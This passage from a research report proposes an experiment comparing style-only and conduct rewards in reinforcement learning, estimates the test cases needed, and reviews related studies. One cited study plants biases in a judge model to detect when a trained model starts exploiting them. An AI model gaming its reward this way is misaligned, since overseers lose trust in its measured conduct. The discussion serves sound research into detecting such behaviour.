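| Both | Conduct may improve more than with the conduct reward alone | Conduct improves no more than with the conduct reward alone |
| Neutral style | Little change | Little change |

The experiment would need several runs of each copy, because the results of reinforcement learning vary from run to run. It would also need many test cases. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two copies takes roughly 1,600 cases per copy, and detecting the 2.95-point difference that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found would take about 4,500.

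The judge's errors are another difficulty. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a training environment with known biases planted in the judge model, so that they could see when a model starts to exploit them. Researchers could plant a bias toward one modest phrase and test whether a model that learns to exploit it also behaves differently elsewhere.

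No published study appears to have made this comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed only the judge's criteria, but those criteria could reward agreement as well as tone, and they tested only single chat replies. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared two rewards on the same conversations and tested agents, but neither reward was for wording alone. Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded a display by itself when they trained small models to talk about feelings, but they had no matching reward for conduct and no agent tasks.
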